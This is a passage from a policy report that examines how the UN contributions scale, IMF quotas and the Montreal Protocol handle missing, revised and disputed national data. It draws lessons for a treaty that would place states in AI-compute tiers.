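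Libya is the clearest example. Its rate rose from 0.018 percent in the 2022–2024 scale to 0.040 percent in the current one, although its economy shrank between 2017 and 2022. The increase came from revised income data that Libya had supplied. At the 2024 budget, the difference is about $690,000 a year. Libya would probably have paid more in 2022–2024 if the UN had received the revised figures in time, but the new scale raised only its future bills.

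Somalia's income figures changed even more, with little effect on its bill. Its measured share of world income rose from 0.002 percent to 0.010 percent between the two scales. Its economy grew by 5.9 percent a year in dollars, far too slowly to explain a fivefold increase, so most of the change must have come from new or revised data. Somalia had been paying the minimum rate of 0.001 percent, and its rate rose to only 0.002 percent.

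Reopening old bills would be awkward for the UN because the scale has to add up to 100 percent. A refund for one state would mean a higher charge for others, including states whose figures were correct. With fixed tier boundaries, by contrast, a treaty could move one state from the heavy tier to the light one without changing any other state's duties.

Under rule 160, a government that expects its revised income figures to raise its rate can keep its lower rate for up to three years by reporting them after the Committee has finished its work. Most members would save too little for this to be very tempting, but a similar rule in a compute treaty could let a state avoid inspectors for three years.

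### The dispute over annual recalculation

Since 1997 the Committee has considered a proposal to update the scale annually. The Assembly would still fix the method for three years, but each year the Division would replace the oldest income year in each average with the newest.

Supporters on the Committee think this would measure capacity to pay more accurately, especially for countries that have just suffered a war, a natural disaster or a pandemic. It would also include late and revised figures sooner. States would get several small changes instead of one large change every three years, and the timing would match the UN's budget, which is now annual.

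Many members disagree, mostly for practical reasons. The Assembly would have to approve a new scale every year, and states could fight over it each time. Governments would find it harder to plan their own budgets. The UN bills states separately for peacekeeping and would have to send those bills at least twice a year, which could leave missions short of cash. Some other international organisations use the UN scale and would also have to adjust.

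The scale can be recalculated before its three-year period ends. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions, 85th session (2–20 June 2025)* (2025) includes an updated version of the 2025–2027 scale, less than six months after that scale took effect. The update was for information and did not change any state's rate. At the same session, the Committee put off the question of annual recalculation for further study.

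The UN's early history shows that frequent updates are useful only if new data come in. The first scale, for 1946 and 1947, relied on income figures from 1938 to 1940. The UN then set a new scale every year from 1948 to 1955, but the five scales for 1948 to 1952 all used figures from 1945, 1946 or 1947, so a state's rate could change each year without newer information about its income.

The case for frequent updates is much stronger for compute tiers, because compute can triple in one year and a three-year freeze would be far too long. The UN's members mainly fear that frequent updates would bring an annual political fight. That risk would be smaller if a technical body could move a state between tiers by applying an agreed rule, without a vote of all the members.

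### Three appeals over exchange rates

In 2024, Iran, Lebanon and Libya each asked the Committee to review their figures over exchange rates. A national income of 100 billion pesos converts to $10 billion at ten pesos to the dollar but only $1 billion at a hundred, so the choice of rate can matter more than the quality of the income data.

The UN normally converts a country's income to dollars at the "market exchange rate" that the country's monetary authority reports to the IMF. Despite the name, this can be an official rate that the government sets. If prices rise sharply while the official rate barely moves, the country's income in dollars looks far too high. Between 2017 and 2022, prices across the economy rose by an average of 51 percent a year in Lebanon and 36 percent in Iran.

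The Committee looks for such distortions with two tests. One compares the growth of a country's income per person with the world's, and the other checks whether its exchange rate looks out of line with its prices. In 2024 the tests flagged seven countries: Angola, Iran, Lebanon, South Sudan, Sudan, Venezuela and Yemen. The Committee then reviewed each case.

Iran sent its deputy foreign minister to argue for the rate that the UN uses for its own transactions there. The Committee agreed that the market rate distorted Iran's income, but for 2018 to 2022 it replaced it with the annual price-adjusted rate instead. This method adjusts the exchange rate each year for the country's inflation relative to that of the United States. If prices rose 50 percent in the country and 5 percent in the United States, a dollar would buy about 43 percent more of the local currency. The adjusted rate gave Iran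 a higher income than the rate it had requested would have. One member still preferred the rate Iran requested.

Lebanon's diplomats described limits on cash withdrawals and the loss of almost two-thirds of the central bank's hard-currency reserves. The Committee applied the same price-adjusted method for the same years. This method gave a lower income than either the market exchange rate or the UN's own rate, and Lebanon's share of the budget fell from 0.036 percent to 0.022 percent.

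The Committee rejected Libya's request and kept the market rate because it saw no reason to depart from the criteria it applied to other members. Libya therefore had to accept the full effect of its revised income data.

The tests seem to have mattered more than the appeals. Of the states that appealed, the tests had flagged Iran and Lebanon, which got new rates, but not Libya, which didn't. Venezuela was also flagged, and it got a price-adjusted rate without appealing. The other four flagged countries kept their market rates, and the Committee found that the alternatives made no material difference for Angola and Yemen. A compute treaty could use similar tests to trigger a review of a state's declaration, for example when the state's reported chips are far out of line with its electricity use. The tests would not decide the result of the review.

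Other disputes were about territory, and better statistics could not have settled them. One Committee member wanted to move the data for Mayotte from France to Comoros, add Northern Cyprus to Cyprus, and use the results of Russia's latest census. Another member objected that the census included Crimea. The other members rejected the proposal, and the Committee lacked the quorum for a vote. The parties to a treaty that counts chips by location would need to decide in advance which state is responsible for a data centre in disputed territory.

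### The jump at the low-income line

A country qualifies for the low-income discount if its income per person, after the debt deduction, is below the world average. In the current scale, the line is $11,897 in the three-year calculation and $11,473 in the six-year one. The discount is:

discount = 80 percent × (line − country's income per person) ÷ line

A country whose income per person is half the line gets a 40 percent discount, which shrinks towards zero as its income approaches the line. A country above the line helps pay for the discounts given to others, which adds 13.6 percent to its share in the six-year calculation. If a country's income per person rises from $11,400 to $11,500, it loses a discount of about 0.5 percent and takes on this surcharge, so an income increase of less than 1 percent raises its calculated share by about 15 percent.

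In the three-year calculation for the current scale, Russia and China both crossed the line above which countries pay for others' discounts instead of receiving one. Russia's budget rate rose by 12.2 percent, even though its share of world income slipped from 1.914 to 1.911 percent. China's rate rose by 31.1 percent, while its share of world income grew by 10.6 percent. In the six-year calculation China was still below the line and received a discount, and the current scale averages the two results.

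That averaging softens the jump, because a country that crosses the line in only one calculation gets about half of it. Until 1979, all members shared the cost of the discount, which also reduced the jump but could leave countries just below the line paying more than they saved. In 1986 the UN began to limit how much any rate could change from one scale to the next. The limits were complicated and caused their own distortions, and the UN had removed their effects by the 2001–2003 scale. The Committee was still studying the jump in June 2025.

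Crossing a boundary between compute tiers could bring a much larger jump in a state's duties, perhaps from filing a short form to hosting resident inspectors. The treaty could make this jump smaller by phasing in the heavier duties, for instance by requiring more detailed declarations first and adding inspections only if a second count also put the state above the boundary.

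## IMF quotas: filling gaps in members' data

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. Like the UN, it compares the economies of almost every country and has to estimate figures that some do not supply. But an IMF member with a larger economy gets more votes and can borrow more, as well as having to pay more, so governments have different reasons to distort their figures than they do at the UN.

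The IMF assigns each member a quota, measured in special drawing rights (SDRs), its unit of account. One SDR was worth about $1.40 in 1994. According to the Congressional Research Service (1994), the quota determines how much capital a member pays in, how many votes it has, how much it can borrow, and how many newly issued SDRs it receives. In 1994, a member could potentially borrow up to 68 percent of its quota in a year. Russia's quota was SDR 4.3 billion, so its annual limit was about SDR 2.9 billion.

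Votes are not exactly proportional to quotas because every member also gets the same number of basic votes. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*, reports that Ethiopia has 0.06 percent of all quotas but 0.09 percent of the votes.

### The formula and its data

IMF staff use a formula to calculate what share of total quotas each member's economy would justify. The current version dates from 2008, and the IMF's *2020 Quota Data Update* (2021) sets it out:

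calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the member's percentage of the world total:

- GDP is an average over three years. Market exchange rates have a weight of 60 percent, and purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices between countries, has a weight of 40 percent.
- Openness is the money that flows in and out of the country for trade, income and transfers, averaged over five years.
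- Variability measures how far the country's receipts from abroad, including net capital inflows, swing around their trend over 13 years. A country with unstable receipts is more likely to need a loan.
- Reserves are the government's holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets, averaged over 12 months.

The exponent of 0.95 slightly shrinks the shares of large members and raises those of small ones. The staff then rescale the results to add up to 100 percent. In the 2020 update, China had 16.2 percent of world GDP, 11.1 percent of openness, 11.7 percent of variability and 28.4 percent of reserves. The weighted sum is 14.6 percent, which the exponent and rescaling reduced to 13.4 percent. The same steps raised Bangladesh's weighted sum from 0.30 to 0.34 percent.

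### Why members want a higher figure

Many IMF members want a higher quota because they value the votes and credit more than the capital they have to pay in, whereas UN members generally want a lower figure.

A dispute over Czechoslovakia's quota shows how much a few percentage points can matter to a government. Before the country split in two at the end of 1992, IMF staff calculated that 69.61 percent of its quota, assets and liabilities should go to the Czech Republic. The two governments had divided everything else two to one. According to the IMF's *Becoming a Universal Institution*, a history of the Fund's membership, the Slovak government asked the IMF to use the same ratio and wrote that the difference was of "enormous significance". Two days before the split, the Executive Board, which runs the IMF's daily business, refused because it did not want countries to decide for themselves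 how to allocate their quotas.

The incentive also affects which errors a government will point out. Iran and Lebanon complained to the UN about exchange rates that made their incomes look too high. At the IMF, the same distortion raises a member's calculated share, so the member has little reason to mention it and the staff have to find it themselves. In the *2019 Quota Data Update* (2021), the staff replaced Venezuela's reported GDP because distorted official exchange rates had left it "grossly inflated". They did the same for Yemen a year later.

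In a compute treaty, states' incentives to misreport their compute would depend on what came with the heavy tier. If it brought only inspections, states would want to understate their compute. If it also brought votes in the treaty's council or easier access to chips, some would want to overstate it, and the technical body would have to check for exaggeration as well as concealment.

### From reported data to estimates

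The IMF's *Quotas—Data Update and Simulations* (2016) describes the order in which staff look for figures. They start with International Financial Statistics, a database of figures that central banks and statistical offices report. If a figure is missing, they go to the database behind the World Economic Outlook, the IMF's regular economic forecast. That database includes estimates by IMF economists. If the figure is missing there too, they use staff reports on the country or ask its country desk, the IMF economists who follow it.

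Most gaps are in the balance of payments, the record of a country's transactions with the rest of the world, which provides the data for openness and variability. The IMF had 189 members at the time of each of these updates:

| Balance-of-payments data | 2016 update | 2019 update | 2020 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2002–14 | 2005–17 | 2006–18 |
| Members that reported at least some data | 176 | 178 | 180 |
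| Members whose own data needed no supplement | 126 | 152 | 157 |
| Members in neither database | San Marino, Somalia | San Marino | San Marino |

As reporting improved, the share of members with some gap in these data fell from a third in 2016 to about a sixth in 2020. The IMF (2025) has since extended the database to 2023, but its updates from 2021 to 2025 are tables of figures with no new count of the gaps.

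GDP data were more complete. In 2016 the two databases covered 186 members. The staff used members' own figures for 131 of them and World Economic Outlook figures for 18. For the other 37, they took the last figure the member had reported and applied the Outlook's growth rates to it. For example, if a country last reported a GDP of 100 for 2012, and the Outlook showed growth of 5 percent in 2013 and 4 percent in 2014, the staff would enter 105 and 109.2. If a member's last reported figure was from 2009 or earlier, they discarded it and used the Outlook's figures directly.

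A technical body could update its estimate of a state's chip stock in the same way, by starting from the last verified figure and adding estimated imports and production since then. Because chip stocks grow so fast, it would need a much shorter time limit than the IMF's.

After the staff have filled the gaps, the country desks check whether the full set of figures looks reasonable. If a desk has clearly better data, the staff can replace even a figure that the member reported. In 2020 they did this for the GDP of Burkina Faso, Madagascar and Niger, which had revised their figures but had not yet sent the revisions to the main database. The IMF can do this because it has economists following each member. A new treaty body would probably have to build such a staff before it could override a state's declaration with much confidence.

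### The cutoff date and late improvements

The IMF has updated the database every year since 2008. The staff normally accept new figures until 31 January and then calculate every member's share from the same set of data. For the 2020 update, they used figures available on 31 January 2020 and the World Economic Outlook from the previous autumn, although the data ended in 2018. A fixed date also makes it harder for a member to revise its figures after seeing the results.

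In 2020 IMF staff made an exception for an international price survey published in May. They had been estimating price levels by extending the results of a 2011 survey, and the new results, for 2017, showed that these estimates had drifted. Emerging and developing countries' share of world GDP at purchasing power parity was 59.8 percent with the new survey and 62.5 percent with the old one.

The error had been fairly large, but this measure of GDP has a weight of only 20 percent in the formula, so the group's calculated quota share fell by half a percentage point. If a compute tier were based on a single number, an error in that number would have its full effect. For example, if the technical body found that it had been overestimating the speed of one widely used chip, it might have to move several states to a different tier at once.

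### Somalia and Syria

For years, IMF staff had no current data for Somalia and used figures from an earlier quota review, whose database ended in 1994. For the 2016 update, they found better data in a 2015 report, but it covered only 2013 and 2014. They therefore assumed that the figures for every earlier year were the same as those for 2013.

A rule for filling gaps can be sensible for one variable and misleading for another. This assumption is a poor fit for variability, which is meant to measure how unstable a country's receipts are. With the gaps filled, 12 of the 13 years had identical values, so Somalia looked very stable over a period when it was mostly at war.

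Syria has not reported data since 2010, so IMF staff have repeated its 2010 GDP for each later year. In the 2020 update, this gave Syria 0.285 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates, more than New Zealand's 0.247 percent, although Syria had been in a civil war since 2011. Its share falls a little each year because its GDP figure stays the same while the rest of the world's grows.

In a compute treaty, the same method could reward a state that stops reporting. If the treaty set its tiers by share of world compute and kept using the state's last reported figure, the state's calculated share would fall by about two-thirds in a year of growth like 2025. The state could therefore reach the light tier even if it bought chips as fast as everyone else.

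Syria kept its quota despite the missing reports. The IMF was much harsher with Czechoslovakia, which changed its exchange rate without consulting the Fund and then refused to supply the data the Fund needed to assess the change. The IMF forced Czechoslovakia out at the end of 1954, and it did not return until 1990.

### A criterion the IMF could not calculate

In 2000 a group of outside experts proposed a simpler formula:

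calculated share = 2/3 × GDP + 1/3 × variability

The experts wanted variability to include long-term capital flows, such as foreign investment and long-term loans, which had become more important to countries' finances. IMF staff tried to calculate the results with data for 1987 to 1999 and described the attempt in *External Review of Quota Formulas* (2001).

IMF staff found enough data for only 74 of the 183 members at the time. Fewer than half of all members had reported complete figures for direct investment, and none had complete figures for what they owed on long-term loans. The staff left out China because they could not separate its foreign capital flows from those between the mainland and Hong Kong. Even for the 74, the staff often had to guess whether a blank entry meant zero or a missing figure, and they generally treated it as zero. A compute treaty could avoid that problem by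 requiring states to enter zeros explicitly in their registers.

The 74 countries held 83 percent of all quotas, so the staff could show roughly how the formula would shift power among groups of countries. But they could not use the formula to set quotas for the other 109 members. Compute is concentrated in a few countries, so a measure that works for the largest owners could likewise cover nearly all the world's chips and leave most of a treaty's members without a tier.

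The staff concluded that the lack of data on capital flows made deriving new formulas "a very challenging task". Politics was also an obstacle, because the proposed formula would have raised the calculated share of the United States from 17.7 to 23.5 percent, and several IMF directors had insisted that any new formula needed wide support.

The 2008 formula includes capital flows after all, but it uses each country's total net flows without separating long-term investment from short-term, so members need to report less. A compute treaty could make a similar compromise. Its drafters might prefer to count only chips used for training, but if states cannot separate these from the chips that run finished models, the treaty could count both.

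### Calculated shares and actual quotas

A bad estimate does limited harm at the IMF because governments negotiate quotas, and the shares calculated by the formula are one input. In the 2020 update, China's calculated share was 13.4 percent, but its actual share under the last agreed distribution was 6.4 percent. The United States had a calculated share of 14.9 percent and an actual share of 17.4 percent. These gaps are far larger than most errors the staff could make when estimating a missing year.

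In December 2023 the members agreed to raise all quotas by 50 percent. *IMF greenlights 50% quota boost for global financial stability* (Kipruto, 2023) reports that governments with 92.9 percent of the votes approved the increase, which needed 85 percent. The United States has more than 15 percent, so it can block such a decision alone. Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas* notes that the deal left out the reallocation of voting shares that many countries had demanded. Because every quota was to rise by the same proportion, an error in one member's calculated share would not have affected its new quota.

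Members must then consent to their increases in writing, and no increase can take effect until members with at least 85 percent of total quotas have done so (IMF, 2025). In May 2026 the Executive Board extended the deadline for consent to 15 November, almost three years after the vote (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). In October 2025, two members had still not consented to the increase that governments agreed on in 2010 under an earlier review.

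These safeguards would not work well for compute tiers. An IMF member usually has reason to consent, because it gains votes and credit. A state facing heavier duties would have reason to refuse, and a consent rule would let it veto its own classification. A vote of all members would protect states from mistaken estimates, but a powerful state could gather enough support to stay in the light tier. If the technical body's estimate binds a state immediately, the state needs some other protection, such as a quick review by people who did not make the estimate.

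### The former Soviet republics

The IMF had to set quotas with unusually poor data in 1992, after the Soviet Union broke into 15 countries. The Soviet Union had helped negotiate the Fund's founding agreement in 1944, but Stalin decided not to join, partly because membership would have forced him to disclose basic economic data. Almost half a century later, outsiders still knew little about the size of the Soviet economy or how much each republic contributed to it.

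Steinberg's *Economies of the former Soviet Union* explains why economists could not readily estimate the new countries' GDP. Soviet statisticians had used a different system of accounts, which left out many services, and the new governments had not yet set up reporting systems to replace it. Foreign economists had to reconstruct output from old Soviet accounts.

The republics applied to join between September 1991 and March 1992, and IMF staff visited each one to collect data. On 28 February, the Executive Board received the IMF's *Quota Calculations for the Republics of the Former Soviet Union* (1992), a paper on how to do the calculations. The IMF's *Republics of the Former Soviet Union* (1992) followed three weeks later and covered qualitative factors and the ratio of actual to calculated quotas, so the Board had more than the formula's results to consider.

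The IMF made up for weak data partly by comparing a new country with existing members. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a normal step in setting a first quota, in which the IMF adjusts the calculated figure to fit those of members with similar economies. Russia's quota was the ninth largest, immediately after Canada's. A technical body could likewise compare a state that files no register with states that have verified stocks and similar electricity use, chip imports and AI companies.

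The 15 former Soviet states joined the IMF quickly. Lithuania became a member on 29 April 1992 and Russia on 1 June, and 14 of the 15 had joined by late September. Tajikistan followed in April 1993. If the IMF had waited for reliable national accounts, these countries could not have borrowed from it during the worst years of their economic transition.

Better data later became available, but quotas adjusted slowly. The 2001 exercise also updated the older formulas then in use with data up to 1999. Russia's calculated share was 1.36 percent, about half its actual share of 2.78 percent. Kazakhstan's calculated share was 0.31 percent, above its actual share of 0.17 percent. The collapse of the Russian economy in the 1990s probably explains much of Russia's gap, so the gap is not a reliable measure of the error in the first estimates.

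The IMF cannot cut a member's quota without that member's consent, so a country whose first quota was too high can keep it indefinitely. A compute treaty with the same rule would let a state keep a tier whose obligations were too light long after inspectors had counted its chips.

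## The Montreal Protocol: temporary developing-country status

The closest precedent for provisional compute tiers is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty has two classes of states, and a state's class depends partly on its measured consumption of these chemicals per person. In the 1990s many developing countries could not supply that figure, but the treaty's staff had to classify them anyway because the class determined their deadlines and whether they could receive money. The treaty's members put a time limit on these provisional classifications, whereas an IMF quota based on poor data can last indefinitely.

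### Article 5 and its benefits

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country qualifies for lighter duties if it consumes less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main controlled chemicals. These are CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used to fight fires. For a country of 10 million people, the limit is 3,000 tonnes a year. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone.

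A country that qualified could delay the original controls by ten years. To qualify, it had to be below the limit when the treaty took effect for it or at some later time before 1999, and it then had to stay below the limit. Diplomats call these Article 5 countries. There were 147 of them in December 2025, according to EIA (2025), an environmental campaign group. That is about three-quarters of the treaty's 198 parties.

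Article 5 countries can also get money from the Multilateral Fund, which pays for projects such as converting factories to other chemicals. If a country cannot meet its obligations because this help was inadequate, it can notify the treaty's secretariat. The other parties must then discuss the case before anyone can start the non-compliance procedure against it.

A country's consumption figures determine both its class and its baseline, the level from which it must make later cuts. For CFCs, the baseline is the country's average consumption from 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever is lower. A country near the limit for developing-country status therefore has a reason to report a low figure, while one far below it can gain from reporting a high figure, because a higher baseline lets it consume more later. A compute treaty would create the same mixed incentives if it assigned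 tiers by chip stock and capped each state's future growth as a percentage of that stock.

The per-person limit itself would be a poor model for compute. If the limit were one H100-equivalent for every 10,000 people, a country of 1.4 billion could hold 140,000 of them and stay in the light tier.

### The 1994 rules for missing data

In 1994 the parties agreed on how to treat developing countries with incomplete data. Their rules are in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5*.

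Under the decision, the secretariat temporarily places each country inside or outside Article 5 "based on the information available", with no fixed presumption either way. It encourages the country to seek help in establishing accurate data from the Executive Committee, which runs the Multilateral Fund, and the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties that deals with compliance.

A country can hold temporary Article 5 status for two years, by which time it must have reported its data. If it has sought help from both committees, it can have an extension of up to two more years. The less favourable classification, outside Article 5, has no time limit, but a country that the secretariat places there has good reason to report if its true consumption is low.

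A separate one-year deadline starts when the Executive Committee approves a country programme (a national plan for phasing out the chemicals) and institutional strengthening (money for a government office to run the plan). If the country has not reported its base-year data by then, it loses its temporary status, unless a meeting of the parties decides otherwise.

These rules let the parties judge whether a government is unable or unwilling to report by how it responds to help. A compute treaty could do the same by extending a state's provisional tier only if the state lets the technical body's staff help with its register.

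A compute treaty would need much shorter periods, because chip stocks grow so fast. It would also need a better starting date. Decision VI/5 counts the two years from its own adoption in 1994, so on a literal reading even the longest extension ended in 1998. The decision has no separate period for countries that joined later, although many of the countries without data had joined recently. It would be simpler to start each period when a state receives its provisional tier.

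A country with temporary Article 5 status can apply for project money straight away. If its data later put it outside Article 5, the Fund keeps paying for projects already approved but can't approve new ones. The decision does not require the country to repay anything.

Keeping old projects going makes sense under the Montreal Protocol because they serve the treaty's purpose in any country. A refrigerator factory that stops using CFCs helps the ozone layer whether or not its government was entitled to the money. The same rule would be dangerous for AI training. If a light-tier state got permission for a large training run and then turned out to belong in the heavy tier, letting the run finish could produce a system that the AI treaty was meant to prevent.

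### When the data or the class turns out to be wrong

Countries may correct the data they have submitted for any year, with a note explaining the change, but the correction does not change their class for that year. For example, a country that reported 0.31 kilograms per person for 1995, which put it outside Article 5, would remain outside it for that year even if it later found that the true figure was 0.29. If it had reported 0.29 and later corrected the figure to 0.31, it would keep its Article 5 status for that year.

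With this freeze, a country has less to lose by admitting that it reported too little, since it keeps its status for the year in question. The freeze also stops a country from revising its figures to avoid paying a bill it has already received. The weakness is that a country that deliberately reports a low figure keeps the benefit for that year, even if it later has to correct the figure.

Decision VI/5 has other rules for a developing country that is first classified outside Article 5 and later reclassified under it. The country does not have to contribute to the Multilateral Fund, and the parties disregard any unpaid contributions for the years in which it is reclassified. It can use the rest of the ten-year delay, so a country reclassified after three years would have seven left. However, the parties urge it not to ask the Fund to finance its national programme.

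If the secretariat placed a country outside Article 5 without complete data, and complete data later prove that this was wrong, the restriction "will not apply". This could also be read as removing the exemption from contributions, but that would punish the country for the secretariat's mistake. The sensible reading is that the country can ask for money like any other Article 5 country.

The freeze and the exception are mostly consistent because they address different mistakes. Under the freeze, a country bears the consequences of figures it submitted itself. The exception helps a country whose class the secretariat had to guess, and it restores access to funding without clearly changing the country's class for past years.

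These rules can still conflict if a country submits partial figures. Suppose the secretariat uses those figures to place the country outside Article 5, and complete figures later show that it belonged inside. As a correction, the new figures can't change the country's class for that year, but they are also complete data that prove the original classification wrong. It is unclear whether the country would still owe its contribution for the year. A compute treaty could avoid this problem by applying the freeze only to registers that a state has declared complete.

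### Thirteen states without data

The Implementation Committee spent much of its early years seeking data that parties had not reported. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, found that the committee had invited 16 parties to explain why they persistently failed to report. Four did not cooperate. Half of those it questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent data shortly before it.

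Victor thought money for collecting data mattered even more for developing countries than the questioning. The committee had helped make funding depend on a country's first report of baseline data. By the end of 1995 it had threatened only one country, Mauritania, with the loss of funding, and the threat worked almost immediately. One case is weak evidence, but Mauritania had a lot to lose, since the Fund has approved about $2.4 million for it over the years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

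By 2002, 13 countries with temporary Article 5 status had reported no data. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/14* lists them and notes that many had only recently joined the treaty. Twelve had already received help with data collection. The parties declared all 13 in breach of their reporting duties and urged them to work with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), but did not revoke any country's temporary status.

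A year later, most of them had reported some data. The table combines two Ozone Secretariat documents, *Decision XV/17* on temporary status and *Decision XV/18* on baselines.

| Position in 2003 | Countries from the 2002 list |
|---|---|
| Reported data and left temporary status | Cambodia, Nauru, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Suriname |
| Reported baseline data | Micronesia, Palau, Vanuatu |
| No longer listed as having reported nothing, but still missing some baseline data | Djibouti, Liberia |
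| Still reported nothing | Cape Verde, São Tomé and Príncipe, Somalia |

The five countries in the top row left temporary status because they had come into compliance with their reporting duties.

Guinea-Bissau was added to the list, alongside the three countries that had still reported no data. All four had received help with data collection, and the parties again urged them to report but did not withdraw their status. By 2004 they were no longer on the list, probably because they had reported. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/18* names only Afghanistan and the Cook Islands, both of which had recently joined the Protocol.

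The parties therefore got the data from most of these countries without carrying out the threat in the 1994 rules. It is unclear how much the help, the threat and the passage of time each contributed. Countries that had just joined would probably have taken a while to report under any rule.

The parties could also wait for data at little risk, because many of the countries on the list were very small. A country of 100,000 people reaches the limit at 30 tonnes a year, so if the secretariat had misjudged a few of them, the extra damage to the ozone layer would have been slight. Parties to a compute treaty could be equally patient with a state that has little electricity and no sign of large data centres. Giving the light tier to a state whose trade records suggest large chip imports would be much riskier.

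### Changing a baseline

A country may find that figures it reported were wrong. Correcting an ordinary year's figure requires only the explanatory note from the 1994 rules, but the parties made baseline figures harder to change because they affect every later limit. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/15*, from 2001, the country first applies to the Implementation Committee, which checks the case with the secretariat and the Executive Committee. A meeting of all the parties must then approve the change.

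The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/19* (2003) places the burden of proof on the country, which must identify the wrong figure, propose a new one, and explain why the old figure is incorrect and the new one correct. It must also show how it collected and checked the data. Suitable evidence includes invoices, shipping and customs papers, surveys, and information about the economy and the industries that use the chemicals. If the committee is not satisfied, the country can invite a representative to visit and review what is missing.

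The parties accept that some records no longer exist. For some of the early base years, a country without actual data can submit its own best possible estimate, and the secretariat offers to help, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/15*. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change is stricter because its reviewers can replace missing data with deliberately cautious estimates. Under the Montreal Protocol, Turkmenistan asked to raise its 1998 baseline for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from zero to 14.3 tonnes. It supported the request partly with inspections of the sites that used the chemical, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/24*.

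Most recent requests are about hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that replaced many of the older chemicals. The parties added HFCs to the treaty in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment. For most Article 5 countries, the baseline is average HFC consumption from 2020 to 2022 plus an allowance based on HCFCs, an older group of chemicals. Many customs services had no separate codes for HFCs in those years, so governments often had to guess how much they had consumed.

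The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025), from the committee's July meeting, covers ten years of such requests. Between 2015 and 2024, the committee approved all four requests to change HCFC baselines but only two of twelve for HFCs. Most of the others failed because the country could not formally prove that the chemicals had entered its market.

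Nigeria's request was one of those that failed at first. Nigeria had estimated its consumption from information supplied by users because its customs service would not release its data. The committee asked for more information, Nigeria supplied invoices covering every proposed change, and the committee supported the request in July 2025. The revision roughly doubles the figure for Nigeria's average HFC consumption from 2020 to 2022, from the equivalent of 9.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to 19.3 million. Nigeria's limit is 100 percent of its baseline until 2028 and 20 percent from 2045, so the revision lets it consume an extra 9.8 million tonnes a year until 2028 and about 2 million a year from 2045.

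Tuvalu got its change with much less evidence. Its importers could not provide invoices, and one had gone out of business. At the committee's request, the government sent a letter saying it was confident in its survey, and the committee accepted this. The revision added about 440 tonnes to Tuvalu's average, less than a twenty-thousandth of Nigeria's increase. A compute treaty could reasonably set a lower standard of evidence for small amounts, though the committee did not announce one.

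Armenia had more trouble documenting its request to raise its baseline by 56 percent. Its invoices covered only 33 of the 249 tonnes it wanted to add for one year. Its representative estimated that 90 percent of purchases had gone through two online marketplaces in Russia. Armenia is in a customs union with Russia and does not monitor trade within it, so it had no customs records of these purchases. One marketplace could supply only limited data and the other supplied none.

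Committee members sympathised but worried that approval would set a precedent for other countries in customs unions. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) for the autumn meeting, they invited Armenia to send more evidence or have an independent expert check its baseline years at the Fund's expense. The expert's report could reach the committee in the second half of 2027, about five years after the last baseline year. Chips also cross borders inside customs unions and through online sellers, so a compute treaty would need a similar but much faster independent check.

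Somalia sent only a verification report to support a 172 percent increase in its 2022 figure, and the committee found this evidence insufficient. Guinea had lost customs papers in a fire, but reports from its importers matched the amounts it claimed, so the committee supported its request. Brazil asked for a lower 2022 figure because some export licences had expired unused or been cancelled. In November 2025 the parties approved changes for Guinea, Morocco, Brazil and several other countries in a single decision, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

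The Ozone Secretariat's agenda for the committee's next meeting, in 2026, again included Armenia and Somalia, along with requests from Belize, Mali and South Africa.

### Countries that called their own data provisional

The secretariat assigns temporary Article 5 status, but in recent years a growing number of countries began to label their own data as provisional. The online reporting form had a checkbox for this. As a result, the committee could not tell whether a country was complying when its figures might still change, and a country could replace a provisional baseline figure without going through the procedure for revising it.

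The secretariat removed the checkbox, and in July 2025 the committee agreed to stop treating any data as provisional. Countries can still correct their figures, but only under the existing rules. Côte d'Ivoire had submitted its 2023 HFC data as provisional, then withdrew the data when it learned that the committee would have to review the label. The withdrawal left it in breach of its reporting duties until it resubmitted the data later that year.

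Mali's case was more serious. The country reported 2024 HFC consumption more than four times its baseline, then explained that it had understood its baseline data to be provisional, which it had never told the secretariat. The committee sent the case to the parties as possible non-compliance, and Mali said it would ask for a higher baseline.

A compute treaty should probably follow the 2025 approach. If a state could mark its own register as provisional, it could delay every consequence of its figures. The technical body should decide whether a tier is provisional, and the state's declaration should count in full until the state corrects it.

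### Reporting in 2025

Almost all countries now report. In 2001, 16 of the 170 parties that should have reported data for 1999 still had not. By 31 October 2025, 194 of 198 had reported for 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/8*. The other four were Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and São Tomé and Príncipe. The parties found them in breach of their reporting duties until their data arrived, and the Ozone Secretariat put all four on the committee's agenda for 2026.

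Late reporting is now a bigger problem than failure to report. Only 170 parties met the deadline of 30 September 2025, and the annual meeting of the parties comes a few weeks later, so the committee has little time to examine late figures. However, the number of parties that left cells blank on their forms fell from more than 70 in 2012 to between 10 and 16 a year from 2019 to 2023, after the secretariat introduced online reporting.

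North Korea reports its data but has stopped answering the committee's requests for explanations. In 2021 it consumed 58.03 tonnes of HCFCs, just above its promised limit of 58 tonnes. Its representatives told the secretariat informally that this was a calculation error. North Korea could have corrected the figure under the 1994 rules with a short note, but it never did. In 2023 it consumed 57.76 tonnes, far above its new target of 33.2.

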